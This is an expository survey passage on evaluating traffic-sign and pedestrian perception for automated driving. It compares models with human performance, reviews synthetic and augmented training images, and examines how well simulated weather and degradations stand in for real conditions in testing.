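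Without any training on the sign classes, the vision-language models in this study identified only 6.6% to 14.3% of the signs when given a list of class names. Adding descriptions of the rules and typical locations raised the best result only to 17.5%. LLaVA, another vision-language model, reached 97.0% after training with such descriptions. These models are fairly old, but larger and newer ones also had difficulties. In *SignReasoner* (2026), the best of several vision-language models not trained for the task, InternVL3-78B (78 billion parameters), described complex signs, such as those for directions and lanes, with 68.0% accuracy.

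*Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) compared small vision-language models with people. It tested nine models with fewer than four billion parameters, small enough for a computer in a car, and added InternVL3-78B for comparison. Twenty-three people each answered 62 multiple-choice questions about simulated and real traffic scenes, with objects 5 to 50 m away.

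On simulated signs, people answered correctly 82.6% of the time and the best small model 86.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the human figure is based on only 115 answers. The models did far worse on pedestrians. People correctly reported whether anyone was crossing the road in 95.7% of simulated scenes, compared with 71.5% for the best small model and 85.9% for InternVL3-78B. In real images, people recognised whether a person was walking left or right in 92.0% of cases, while every model was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

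The models were also sensitive to wording. Rewording the question about pedestrians crossing the road to begin with "Do you see" and include "currently" lowered one model's accuracy by 33.2 percentage points. A model that matches people at reading signs can therefore still be much worse at detecting pedestrians.

These studies also show no single level of human sign reading. People scored 98.84% on cropped German signs and 82.6% on simulated scenes with signs up to 50 m away. Wrong labels can make correct human answers count as errors. In real images without a labelled person, participants' answers were marked wrong 13% of the time, and Theodoridis and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants had noticed distant pedestrians whom the annotators had left out.

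### Human performance as a requirement

Developers also cannot tell from an average score which images a perception component must handle. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, use human experiments to determine this. Their principle is that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the component's either.

They first needed a measure of how strongly a change affects what people see. The settings of an image filter are unsuitable, because the same increase in brightness makes a dark image clearer and a bright one harder to read. Hu and colleagues instead use visual information fidelity (VIF), an established measure of image quality that equals 1 when the altered image is as good as the original and approaches 0 as visual information disappears. They define the visual change Δv as:

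- Δv = 0 if the change is invisible to people or improves the image
- Δv = 1 − VIF otherwise

The measure works for noise, blur and changes in colour or brightness. According to a later paper by the same group, it does not work for geometric changes such as rotation.

They then define two requirements. Correctness preservation concerns accuracy:

accuracy on altered images with Δv ≤ t_c must be at least the accuracy on the original images

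Prediction preservation concerns consistency, which is the share of images that receive the same answer before and after the change:

consistency for Δv ≤ t_p must be at least the consistency for the 5% of images with the smallest changes

Checking prediction preservation does not require correct labels, so developers can do it on any images they have collected. The limits t_c and t_p are based on human performance.

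Hu and colleagues used a checklist of computer-vision hazards to select eight realistic image changes: shifts in red, green and blue values, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and random noise. About 2,000 people recruited online took part in the experiments. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, a short display meant to make the comparison with a network fair. A noise pattern followed to limit further processing in the brain, and participants answered whether the image showed a car. Five people judged every image, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. The experiments produced 80,000 answers for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images.

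The researchers sorted the altered images by Δv and looked for the point at which human performance became significantly worse. These are the resulting limits for ImageNet:

| Change | Accuracy limit t_c | Consistency limit t_p |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| RGB | 0.82 | 0.67 |
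| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For frost, for example, the component's accuracy must not fall under any mixture of changes up to 0.84. The brightness limits are uncertain because Hu and colleagues give 0.87 for both in their preprint's table but 0.8 and 0.86 in the text. A developer who used the higher accuracy limit for brightness would test with stronger changes.

People tolerated surprisingly large changes, especially blur, but the limits apply only to images similar to those tested. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures are tiny, the accuracy limit for JPEG compression fell from 0.94 to 0.60. A manufacturer would therefore have to repeat the experiment with signs and pedestrians recorded by its own camera. Hu and colleagues argue that the effort is modest, since 5,000 answers at 200 milliseconds each add up to only 1,000 seconds of viewing.

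None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. The shortfall varied widely. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, one model's accuracy fell by 8 percentage points. On ImageNet photographs with noise, ResNet50's fell only from 99.53% to 99.08%, and a few models were slightly more consistent than required.

The ImageNet failures are less informative than they seem. To pass with 95% confidence, a model had to beat its original accuracy by 1.645 standard deviations. For ResNet50 on noisy images, the standard deviation was 0.61 percentage points, so the model had to gain 1.0 point and reach 100.53%. Even a perfect score on the altered images would have failed. Larger samples would reduce the sampling error and therefore the required margin.

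The method was more informative when Hu and colleagues used it to compare models. For JPEG compression on CIFAR-10, one model ranked second of seven on accuracy but last on prediction preservation, meaning that compression changed its answers more than those of the other models. On the road, such a model could change its label for a sign from one frame to the next.

A component can also meet the accuracy requirement and still perform poorly. Hu and colleagues illustrate the definition with a classifier that passes despite correctly classifying only one third of the original images and one third of the altered ones. The requirement limits only how much performance may drop when images are altered, so developers still need a separate limit on the error rate.

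### Newer comparisons on distorted images

Two further studies differ on whether models can now recognize distorted images as well as people do. Both used photographs of everyday objects in 16 categories, such as cars, dogs and bottles, so their results apply to signs only indirectly.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the 2022 experiments to 14 kinds of image corruption and 7,718 participants, again showing each image for 200 milliseconds. They plotted accuracy against Δv from 0 to 1 and compared the areas under the human and model curves. None of the 21 models they tested matched human accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. With strong noise, above a Δv of about 0.85, the three best models did better than people.

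They also found that people react almost identically to different types of noise, but the networks do not. Developers can therefore learn less about a network than about a person from a test with one type of noise.

A year later, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *LAION-C*. They argue that the billions of internet images used to train some models already include ordinary blur and noise, so good results on these distortions may only show familiarity. They invented six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. Nineteen students classified the images in a darkened laboratory, viewing each for up to 2.5 seconds and earning a bonus for good results. The best of 58 models clearly beat the best person on three distortions and roughly matched them on the other three, although people did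 better on the strongest version of one of them.

Viewing time cannot explain the disagreement, because the people who did worse than the models had more than ten times as long to look as those in the other study. The more likely reasons are that the studies used different distortions and different models. Blur is more relevant to driving than mosaic distortion, which does not occur on the road, because rain, motion and poor focus all produce blur.

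Li and colleagues also measured whether people and models make errors on the same images. The score is 1 if two observers make errors on exactly the same images and 0 if the overlap is no greater than chance. Between people and models, it ranged from 0 to 0.4. Even models with human-level accuracy often make errors on images that people get right, as the IDSIA committee did with the overexposed diamond.

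### Matching people as a target

Matching human performance on a benchmark is far from a strict enough limit on errors. The best individual in the GTSRB experiment misread one image in 128, while the illustrative requirement for stop signs in the previous section allows one failure in a million encounters. The first rate is per image and the second is per encounter, and a driver who sees a sign many times during an approach does much better than the error rate on single cropped images suggests. A component with the same score per image gains much less from repeated looks if its errors persist throughout the approach.

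Human drivers and machines with the same error rate can also pose different risks. Drivers misread different signs at different times, while every car with the same software is likely to misread the same overexposed sign in the same light. Other road users have some experience of human errors, such as overlooking a speed limit, but may be less prepared for a car that misreads a sign no person would get wrong.

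In other respects the human standard is stricter than necessary. Hu and colleagues concede that their accuracy requirement may seem too hard for machines to meet, but they keep it to make the comparison fair. A car that only operates in a warm climate does not need to tolerate frost as well as a human does. Similarly, a car does not need to read a 15-pixel speed-limit sign if it can still slow down comfortably when the sign appears three times as large.

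The most serious objection is that human vision is the wrong standard for what a car must detect. A requirement to detect whatever a human can see would not cover a pedestrian in dark clothing who is invisible to drivers at night, although that pedestrian is in just as much danger. Radar, lidar or a better camera might detect them, and Shen and colleagues' results for strong noise suggest that networks can sometimes use information that people cannot. Comparing whole vehicles with human drivers, by their crash rates or against the legal standard of a careful and competent driver, raises different questions, because a good driver slows down when they cannot see.

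Human experiments are more useful for deciding which missed signs count as failures. A requirement that a component report "every stop sign" needs a rule for signs that are half hidden by branches or covered in snow. Without one, developers could dismiss inconvenient failures by calling the signs unreadable. If most people can read the sign in a brief look at the same camera image, the miss should count. The hazard analysis then determines what rate of such failures is acceptable, which can be much lower than the human error rate.

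## Augmented and synthetic training images for rare cases

A perception component learns only from its training images, and cameras rarely capture some signs and situations. Developers can fill these gaps by altering existing images (data augmentation) or by producing new ones with a simulator or a generative model (synthetic data). Both methods can greatly improve recognition of rare signs, but they can also teach a network patterns that don't exist on the road.

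### Finding out what is missing

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), from the University of York, sets four criteria for training and test data:

- Relevance means that the images match the intended use. For example, the camera position should be similar to the one on the finished car.
- Completeness means that the images cover the conditions in the ODD, such as sunlight, cloud, headlights on a rural road and street lighting.
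- Balance means that the data contain suitable numbers of examples of each class and condition.
- Accuracy means that the labels are right. If the component must locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, the people labelling the images need a rule for which point of the body counts. AMLAS suggests the point closest to the roadway.

To check completeness, developers divide the ODD into conditions and count the images for each combination. In an example from AMLAS, a classifier has to recognise 43 sign types at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of occlusion, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Developers might find that they have no image of a half-covered 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning.

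GTSRB's 51,840 images would give about three per combination if they were spread evenly. But they show only about 1,700 signs, and all the images of one sign share the same weather and time of day, so most combinations must be empty. A finer division makes the problem worse, as adding five distance bands would raise the number of combinations to 84,280. Under AMLAS, developers need not cover everything, since most practical systems cannot, but they should explain why the remaining gaps are not a problem.

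Maps can help find gaps in the road types a dataset covers. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, use a dataset's GPS positions to look up the surrounding roads in OpenStreetMap, a public map. They found four roundabouts in nuScenes, a widely used dataset from Boston and Singapore, and ten in TruckScenes, which was recorded from a lorry in Bavaria. A search within 10 km of the centre of Darmstadt found 33 roundabouts open to lorries, so recording in one town could add more than the two datasets combined contain. The method is much less useful for things that move or change, because roadworks are rarely on the map and nobody can plan to record a child running into the road.

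### Why more driving is not enough

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a dataset that reflects real-world driving conditions. About 9% of the data comes from night drives, 5% from roads with snow or ice, and 4% from rural roads. If these conditions were independent, all three would coincide in 0.018% of the data, or about 11 minutes in 1,000 hours. The true share could be higher, since snow is more common when nights are long, but few of those minutes would contain any particular rare sign.

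Combining datasets helps only partly. *SearchAD* (2026) covers 90 rare classes, including donkeys, wheelbarrows and temporarily invalidated signs, in images from eleven driving datasets. In its training and validation data, each of the 30 rarest classes appears fewer than 250 times, and some appear fewer than 50 times.

Traffic signs are just as unevenly distributed. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) reports that a few sign types make up much of a night-time dataset from India, while airport and crossroads signs are very scarce. *Contrastive Learning-Driven Traffic Sign Perception* (2025) found that two standard detectors tested on a Chinese dataset did poorly on several sign types with fewer than ten examples.

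Zhao and colleagues found that the small network MobileNetV3 had an average precision of 93% but a recall of only 81% on sign types with fewer than 40 test images, so it gave about a fifth of these rare signs another label.

### Changing an image without changing its meaning

The simplest augmentations rotate, shift, scale or crop a labelled image, or change its brightness, contrast or colour. The software picks the strength of each change at random and stores the new image under the old label, which must still be correct. Mirroring an image, for example, does not affect the label "pedestrian", but a label for the walking direction would have to change. Mirroring can also turn a sign into a different sign, or into one that does not exist.

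In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) trained seven simple classifiers on 7,292 real images of 14 sign types, then trained them again with flipped copies of the images added. Average recognition fell by 6.78%.

Two similar signs illustrate the cause. The no-parking sign has one diagonal bar, and the no-stopping sign has two that cross. Flipping the no-parking sign horizontally makes its bar run the other way. When Temel and colleagues displayed the pattern one classifier had learned for no parking, it contained both diagonals, so it resembled the no-stopping sign. The classifier also confused the two signs more often than before.

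When flipping a training image turns one sign type into another, as it would with a left or right arrow, developers can avoid a wrong label by changing the label too. Lopes da Silva and Ramires Fernandes (2022) did so in *Bridging the Gap between Real and Synthetic Traffic Sign Repositories*. Spata, Horn and Houben (2019) left out horizontal flips in *Generation of Natural Traffic Sign Images Using Domain Translation* because they can produce signs that do not exist.

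### Simulated weather and obstacles

Editing software can add rain, snow, haze, blur or dirt to a clear photograph. Temel and colleagues tested whether training on such images helps. For each sign type, they selected the 20 largest training images and added versions of them with 11 kinds of degradation, 3,080 images in total. Average recognition fell by 0.45%.

Temel and colleagues then replaced the degraded photographs with 3,080 degraded images from a game engine, and performance improved in 72 of 84 combinations of classifier and type of degradation. The average gain ranged from 0.2% to 2.9% depending on the classifier. The most likely reason is that the new images were more varied. The degraded photographs repeated 20 scenes per sign type that were already in the training set, while the game-engine images showed 220 new scenes per type, with different angles and lighting. Recognition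 in haze also improved, although none of the added images contained haze. Temel and colleagues attribute this to haze's similarity to blur and overexposure.

These gains may not carry over to real bad weather, because the researchers used the same editing software to degrade the test images. The classifiers were also simple even for 2017, and the only neural network among them got worse at recognising signs with lens blur.

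In *Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition with Tailored Data Augmentation*, Alsiyeu and Duisebekov (2024) generated over a million images from 220 drawings of signs in Kazakhstan's traffic regulations. Geometric and colour changes produced 2,420 images, and placing each on 20 street photographs produced 48,400. Simulated weather and lighting raised the total to 338,520, and pasting cars, lorries and people over parts of the signs raised it to 1,015,560.

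A detector trained on these images recognised 89.2% of signs in dashcam pictures from Kazakhstan, compared with 83.7% for one trained on GTSRB. The second detector had learned German signs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of augmentation. The million images also contain only 20 street backgrounds.

Pasted obstacles can also make a label effectively wrong. If a lorry covers both digits of a speed-limit sign, the label is still 30, but nothing in the image supports it. Training on many such images would reward the network for guessing.

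### Pasting signs into photographs

A drawing of a sign can also serve as training data when there are no real examples. Lopes da Silva and Ramires Fernandes vary each drawing's colours and distort it to imitate different viewing angles. They overlay a cloudy pattern called Perlin noise, which imitates fading and uneven light, and scatter small coloured blocks over half of the smaller signs to imitate the broken-up symbols in low-resolution images. The background is either a street photograph or a single random colour.

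The resulting images do not look like photographs and are not meant to, but a small network trained only on them correctly classified up to 99.41% of the GTSRB test images, compared with 99.64% for the same network trained on real images. The network reached 99.75% when trained on a mixture of real and synthetic images. The noise patterns raised accuracy from 97.75% to 99.25% in one version of the data.

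The networks trained on synthetic images did better when the researchers tested them on signs from other countries. A network trained on real Belgian images classified 82.4% of German and Croatian signs correctly, while those trained on synthetic versions of the Belgian signs reached about 95%. The Belgian training set has only 4,575 images in 62 classes, which may explain part of the gap.

Adding a missing sign variant to the training set takes little work. Most models misread six Belgian test images showing versions of a sign that were not in the training set. After the researchers added drawings of these versions, the models classified that sign type perfectly. The researchers had chosen the drawings after looking at the test images, so the result does not show how the models would handle variants nobody has noticed. But a manufacturer could use the same approach when a country introduces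 a new sign.

A detector needs whole street scenes for training, so the pasted sign has to fit its surroundings. In *Road images augmentation with synthetic traffic signs using neural networks*, Konushin, Faizov and Shakhuro (2021) use one network to erase an existing sign and fill in the background. They then put a drawing of a rare sign in the same place, which ensures that its position and size are plausible, and use a second network to adapt its appearance to the scene.

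They tested this on a Russian collection with 205 sign types, 99 of which occur only in the test set. A classifier trained on the real images recognised none of the 99. With generated images added, it recognised 69.7% of the rare signs, while recall on frequent signs fell only from 94.9% to 94.4%. However, precision averaged 59% across the rare types, so many reports of a rare sign were wrong, and a false report of a rare prohibition can disrupt driving as much as a missed one.

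Detection improved much less. The detector's score for rare signs rose only from 85.9 to 86.8, and its score for frequent signs hardly changed. Detectors can probably find an unfamiliar sign by its shape and colours, whereas a classifier cannot identify a type it was not trained on.

### Translating drawings into photographs

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn from real photographs how signs look, so developers do not have to program fading or blur by hand. A GAN consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which classifies images as real or generated. Training the two against each other improves both.

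Soufi and Valdenegro-Toro (2019), in *Data augmentation with Symbolic-to-Real Image Translation GANs for Traffic Sign Recognition*, drew a clean symbol over the sign in each photograph and trained a GAN called pix2pix to turn the symbol back into a realistic sign. They then doubled the classifier's training set, either with generated images or with simple alterations of the real ones, and trained the classifier five times on each version. The table gives the average accuracy for some of the methods.

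| Added images | Circular signs | Triangular signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 93.8% |
| Shifted position | 92.2% | 96.7% |
| Changed brightness | 94.9% | 96.2% |
| Changed contrast | 95.5% | 96.1% |
| pix2pix | 94.0% | 95.3% |

The images generated by pix2pix helped, but changing the contrast helped more on circular signs, and shifting the image helped more on triangular ones. This may be partly because the digits pix2pix produced were mostly blurred and unrecognisable. Contrast and brightness changes stopped the classifier from confusing a limit of 40 with 20 or 30, while pix2pix did not. However, the comparison covers signs for which real images already existed, and changing the contrast cannot create images of a sign type that is missing from the data.

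Spata and colleagues used a CycleGAN, which can be trained without matching pairs of drawings and photographs. It translates a drawing into a photograph and back, and training penalises differences between the original drawing and the result, which discourages the generator from changing the symbol. A neural network trained only on the generated images classified 87.6% of GTSRB test images correctly, compared with 95.4% for one trained on real images.

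In a further experiment, Spata and colleagues replaced the real images of only the "pass right" sign with generated ones. Accuracy on that sign fell from 93.5% to 81.1%, but accuracy on the unrelated "end of no overtaking" sign fell from 100% to 27.3%, and on the 20 km/h limit it rose from 51.5% to 97.0%. They could not determine whether the generated images caused these changes or whether the training had converged to a different solution. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.8 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the changes on individual signs.

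The CycleGAN also produced poor backgrounds and often left out the pole. *Fully Automated Traffic Sign Substitution in Real-World Images for Large-Scale Data Augmentation* (Horn and Houben, 2020) therefore keeps the original background. Its software translates a real photograph into a drawing, which makes it easy to separate the sign from the background and work out its angle. The software then tilts the new symbol to the same angle, translates it into a realistic sign with similar light and blur, and blends it into the photograph. This works only when the original and new signs are of the same general type, such as two triangular warning signs.

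A simple classifier trained on 5,000 generated images per class and no real ones reached 84.7%, compared with 88.0% when trained on real images. The best result, 89.8%, came from using all the real images and adding just enough generated ones to make every class as large as the largest.

### Rendering the scene

A simulator lets developers control light, weather and camera settings, and provides exact labels. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) combines rendering with a GAN. The data set contains 500 images of each of 211 German sign types, including some introduced in 2020.

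The process starts with a clean drawing of a traffic sign, which the software fades and covers with a mask for dirt and old stickers. A GAN trained on more than 200 worn signs turns this into a realistic surface. The simulator mounts the sign on a pole, sometimes with other signs, chooses one of 327 surroundings with matching light, and often adds a tree that can cast a shadow. It then traces the light through the scene and adds camera effects such as wrong exposure, lens flare, noise and motion blur.

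A network trained on rendered versions of the 43 GTSRB sign types classified 98.3% of real GTSRB images correctly, while the same network trained on real images reached 99.9%. Training on the rendered images therefore led to more than ten times as many errors. Training on CATERED, an older simulated data set, gave an accuracy of only 76.4%.

| Method | Study | Trained on generated images | Trained on real images |
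|---|---|---|---|
| Image translation | Spata and colleagues | 87.6% | 95.4% |
| Sign substitution | Horn and Houben | 84.7% | 88.0% |
| Full rendering | Sielemann and colleagues | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Altered drawings | Lopes da Silva and Ramires Fernandes | 99.4% | 99.6% |

The studies used different classifiers, and two of them tested on only half of the GTSRB test set, so the gap within each row is more informative than a comparison between rows. Realism was clearly not decisive, since the images that look least like photographs had the smallest gap. However, Lopes da Silva and Ramires Fernandes had an advantage because they matched the brightness of their best version to GTSRB and used four times as many images per class as Sielemann and colleagues.

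Testing on GTSRB also misses some of the simulator's weaknesses. The rendered signs do not reflect headlights back towards the car as real signs do, and GTSRB has no night images to expose this. The benchmark excludes the other 168 sign types. A network trained on all 211 types reached 99.6%, but it was tested on rendered images, so this result does not show how well it would recognise the rare and new signs on a real road.

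Simulators can also render the same scene in several conditions. *FogDrive* (2026) contains 132,996 moments from simulated drives, with clear camera images and three foggy versions. Half the scenes take place at night, far more than in ordinary driving data. But all of them come from six virtual towns, and each town appears in both the training and test data, so a good test score would not show that a detector can handle fog on unfamiliar streets.

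### Diffusion and video models

Diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, learn to turn random noise into an image step by step. In inpainting, developers mask part of a photograph and the model fills it with a new sign that matches the surrounding light, blur and noise. *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation* (2026) compares inpainting with copying and pasting signs.

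On 19 rare sign types, adding diffusion images multiplied average precision by between 1.23 and 7.40 compared with real data alone, depending on how much of the data the detector trained on. Diffusion was much better than pasting on four types with complex symbols, but pasting was better by one measure when training used 50% or 20% of the data. The rare types had only 84 test examples in total. The researchers also chose sign types that the diffusion model could already draw, so the results may be too optimistic for signs it has never learned, the signs for which developers most need extra images.

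Generative video models, or world models, extend the approach to whole sequences. They take a few frames or a description of a scene, often with the car's planned movement, and generate what the camera would record next. Developers could use them to turn an ordinary drive into a snowy one or add a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. Unlike single images, these sequences can include errors that persist across frames.

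Labels are harder to guarantee for frames from a video model than for those from a simulator. A simulator records where it places each pedestrian, while a video model may distort a person or move them from the position given in the description. Digits on a sign could also change from frame to frame. Developers would have to check the generated frames, and if they did this with the detector they want to improve, the check would favour images that the detector already handles well.

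### When generated images mislead

A network can learn to recognise traces of the generation method instead of the sign. Sielemann and colleagues warn, for example, that networks may learn the edges of pasted signs. The risk is greatest when all the images of a rare sign are synthetic and all the images of common signs are real, because the network can then identify the rare sign in training by a trace that is missing on the road. Developers can reduce this risk by generating common signs as well. About half of the synthetic signs that Konushin and colleagues added for their classifier were of frequent types. Horn and Houben tested their images with a classifier that uses fixed features, partly because a neural network might adapt to artefacts of their method.

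Adding too many images of one class can also reduce accuracy on others. When Horn and Houben replaced 210 real images of the "no entry for lorries" sign with 5,000 generated ones, accuracy on that sign rose from 97.2% to 100%, but accuracy on "end of no overtaking" fell from 84.8% to 63.6%. They attribute the drop to the skewed class sizes. Judging by the percentages, this class probably had only 33 test images, so the drop amounts to about seven more errors. *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026) reports that generated images improved the recognition of rare classes in industrial and medical images, but warns that too many may distort the training distribution.

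AMLAS requires developers to record how they produced each data set, identify the differences between simulation and reality, and show that these differences do not affect safety. For a rare sign, this is difficult without real examples held out of training. Even a few dozen photographs of different physical signs could reveal that a network relies on the edges of pasted signs, although they could not demonstrate a very low error rate. Test images generated by the same process as the training images are a poor substitute because they contain the same artefacts.

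## Testing with degraded and manipulated images

The alterations that produce training images can also produce test images. A training image only has to help the network learn something, but a test image has to cause an error if and only if the real scene would. Sielemann and colleagues consider their rendered signs realistic enough for training but say that the requirements for test data are considerably higher.

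### Sampling realistic conditions

GTSRB contains no night images, so a score of 99% on it says little about a wet November evening. Jöckel and Kläs (2019), in *Increasing Trust in Data-Driven Model Validation*, present a framework for adding such conditions to existing photographs about as often as they occur on the road. They call rain, blur, dirt and other properties that make recognition harder quality deficits, and group them by where they arise:

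- Object: dirt, snow, stickers, faded colours or damage on the sign itself.
- Context: rain, haze, darkness, shadows, or something in front of the sign.
- Sensor: dirt or steam on the lens, motion blur, glare, noise or poor focus.

Testers first define where and when the component will work, in this case in passenger cars on public roads in Germany at any time of day or year. They then draw a graph of the factors that influence the deficits and each other. For example, the time affects the weather and the traffic, and the location determines the type of road and whether trees shade it. Historical records from the German weather service and road data from OpenStreetMap supply many of the probabilities. Experts estimate the probabilities for which no records exist, such as those for the amount of dirt on signs.

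To create a test image, the software follows the graph and samples a time at which people drive, then a place where cars are likely to be at that time, then weather that fits both. Suppose the result is a forest road on a November evening in light rain. The software takes a random photograph of a sign, adds dirt with a greenish tint because of the forest, darkens the scene and draws rain streaks at an angle that depends on the wind and the car's speed. Because all the deficits come from one situation, rain and darkness coincide about as often as they do in reality.

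The software applies object deficits first, then context, then sensor deficits. A dirty sign reflects less light from the headlights, so the software must add the dirt before it calculates how bright the sign looks at night. It adds steam on the lens last because steam looks dimmer in the dark. The software also stores the conditions with each image, along with simulated readings from sensors such as the thermometer and GPS receiver.

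Jöckel, Kläs and Martínez-Fernández, in *Safe Traffic Sign Recognition through Data Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicles Software* (2019), explain how to draw seven of these deficits. For most of them the software creates an opacity layer, which sets how strongly each pixel changes, and a colour layer, which sets what it changes towards:

new pixel = (1 − opacity) × old pixel + opacity × layer colour

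Some deficits affect the sign and the background differently. Backlight, for instance, darkens the sign and brightens the background, so the software first separates the two. It also generates new streaks and dirt patterns for every image so that networks don't learn a fixed pattern.

Groß and colleagues applied an extended version with nine deficits to GTSRB. They took 392 image series, each showing one sign, and altered each series 28 times using situations drawn from a pool of 2.7 million. A network trained on similarly degraded images classified 91.7% of the resulting 329,280 test images correctly. Good networks exceed 99% on the original GTSRB test set, although those results come from different photographs.

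In series of ten images of the same sign, the network misread 7.89% of individual images, and a majority vote was still wrong for 3.69% of the signs after the tenth image. If the network misread individual images independently at the 7.89% rate, the vote would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

The study breaks errors down by position in the series, not by weather or dirt. The software stores the conditions with every image, so developers who use the framework can and should calculate accuracy separately for each condition.

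### Stress tests

In a stress test, developers apply a disturbance to every image, regardless of how often it occurs on the road. Sielemann and colleagues tested a network trained on GTSRB on rendered signs with different levels of motion blur. Its robustness score, which reflects correct answers, fell from 0.90 without blur to 0.88 with medium blur and 0.84 with strong blur. They also estimated which pixels supported the network's answers. The sign's share of this support fell from 74% to 58%, so the network relied more on the background when blur was strong.

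Realistic sampling estimates how often a component will err in its ODD. Stress tests show which conditions it handles badly. The two are connected:

overall error rate = sum over all conditions of (share of driving × error rate in that condition)

Suppose a component misreads 30% of signs in torrential rain, which makes up 0.1% of driving. The rain adds only 0.03 percentage points to the overall error rate, and a realistic sample of 10,000 images would contain about ten images of it. A stress test would reveal the problem, and the manufacturer could exclude torrential rain from the operational design domain (ODD). Measuring a separate error rate for each condition also lets testers recalculate the overall rate if an expert's guess about how often signs are dirty turns out to be wrong.

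Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, use a stricter stress test. For each image that a network classifies correctly, they search a whole range of changes, such as all rotations up to 15 degrees. The image counts as robust only if they find no change that produces a wrong label. They tested two GTSRB networks with accuracies of 99.0% and 97.4%.

At least 93.9% of images were robust to random noise, to rotation and to uniform changes in brightness or hue. The networks did much worse when brightness varied across the image, as it does when a shadow falls on part of a sign, and worse still with a single plain sticker on the sign. Combining changes also reduced robustness. In one test, 94.7% of images were robust to shifting and 93.0% to scaling, but only 85.5% to both together.

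These scores reflect the worst angle or shift the search finds for each image, so they don't estimate error rates on the road, where a car sees signs from many angles. Developers should investigate the conditions that produce low scores, but how much those conditions matter for safety depends on how often they occur.

### Whether simulated weather causes the same errors

Simulated rain can look convincing without affecting a network the way real rain does. Jöckel and Kläs judged their images by eye. They left open which setting best represents 4 mm of rain and whether the simulated deficits reduce accuracy as much as natural ones.

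Even making degraded images look convincing is hard to automate. In an undated article for Fraunhofer IESE, Jöckel and Seifert describe asking ChatGPT 4o, now an old model, to reproduce the framework's deficits. Rain and haze looked acceptable. For darkness, the model dimmed the whole image, although headlights make a sign stand out at night. Requests for dirt or steam had no visible effect.

*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, uses measurement instead of visual judgement to check that its artificial rain and snow are realistic. It compares each with photographs of real weather on two image statistics, and requires the values at every strength to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real values. The paper notes that this does not show whether the models that perform best in artificial weather also perform best in real weather.

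Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using networks that assign a class, such as road or person, to every pixel of a street scene. They measured each network's performance on photographs with 15 artificial corruptions at medium strength, and again on photographs taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night. The table shows how closely the two sets of results agree across networks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

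| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones overall, which would save developers from collecting images in bad weather. That conclusion is too strong for a safety argument, because results in artificial fog predicted little about results in real fog. The frost filter, which overlays a picture of ice, was a better predictor. The standard brightness filter's poor result for night is less surprising, since it makes images lighter.

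One reason for the weak result may be that real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the fog filters in standard corruption tests from physical models, in which the effect depends on distance and visibility. A filter that ignores distance can make a nearby pedestrian too hard to detect and a distant one too easy.

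Correlation also measures only relative performance. If every network made twice as many errors in real snow as in artificial snow, the correlation would be perfect, but the predicted error rate would be half the real one. Tests with artificial snow can therefore help a developer choose between two networks, but they cannot show that either one meets a numerical limit on errors in real snow.

A network trained on GTSRB classified 99.9% of real GTSRB test images correctly but only 89.4% of the signs rendered by Sielemann and colleagues. They interpret this as evidence that their images are challenging, but the network may also be reacting to differences between rendered and real images. When they rendered the signs with a simpler graphics engine, accuracy fell to 87.4%. The choice of engine alone changed the error rate by two percentage points, far more than most safety requirements would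 allow.

A more direct check compares errors object by object. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, argue that a synthetic image is good enough for safety testing if it causes the same safety-relevant errors as a real image of the same scene. For example, a detector that misses a nearby car in the real image should also miss it in the synthetic one, but errors on cars too far away to affect safety do not count.

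Researchers turned 90 street photographs into three sets of artificial images and ran three detectors on the photographs and the artificial images. They counted the nearby objects that a detector found in one version and missed in the other, then adjusted contrast, brightness and sharpness to reduce these mismatches. For one detector and one set of images, there were 123 mismatches with the worst settings and 105 with the best.

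The best settings depended on the detector. On the same images, one detector needed 20% more contrast and another 20% less. A simulation tuned to one network may therefore need retuning when developers replace that network. Cheng and colleagues measured the improvement on the images they had used for tuning, so they could not show that it carries over to new scenes.

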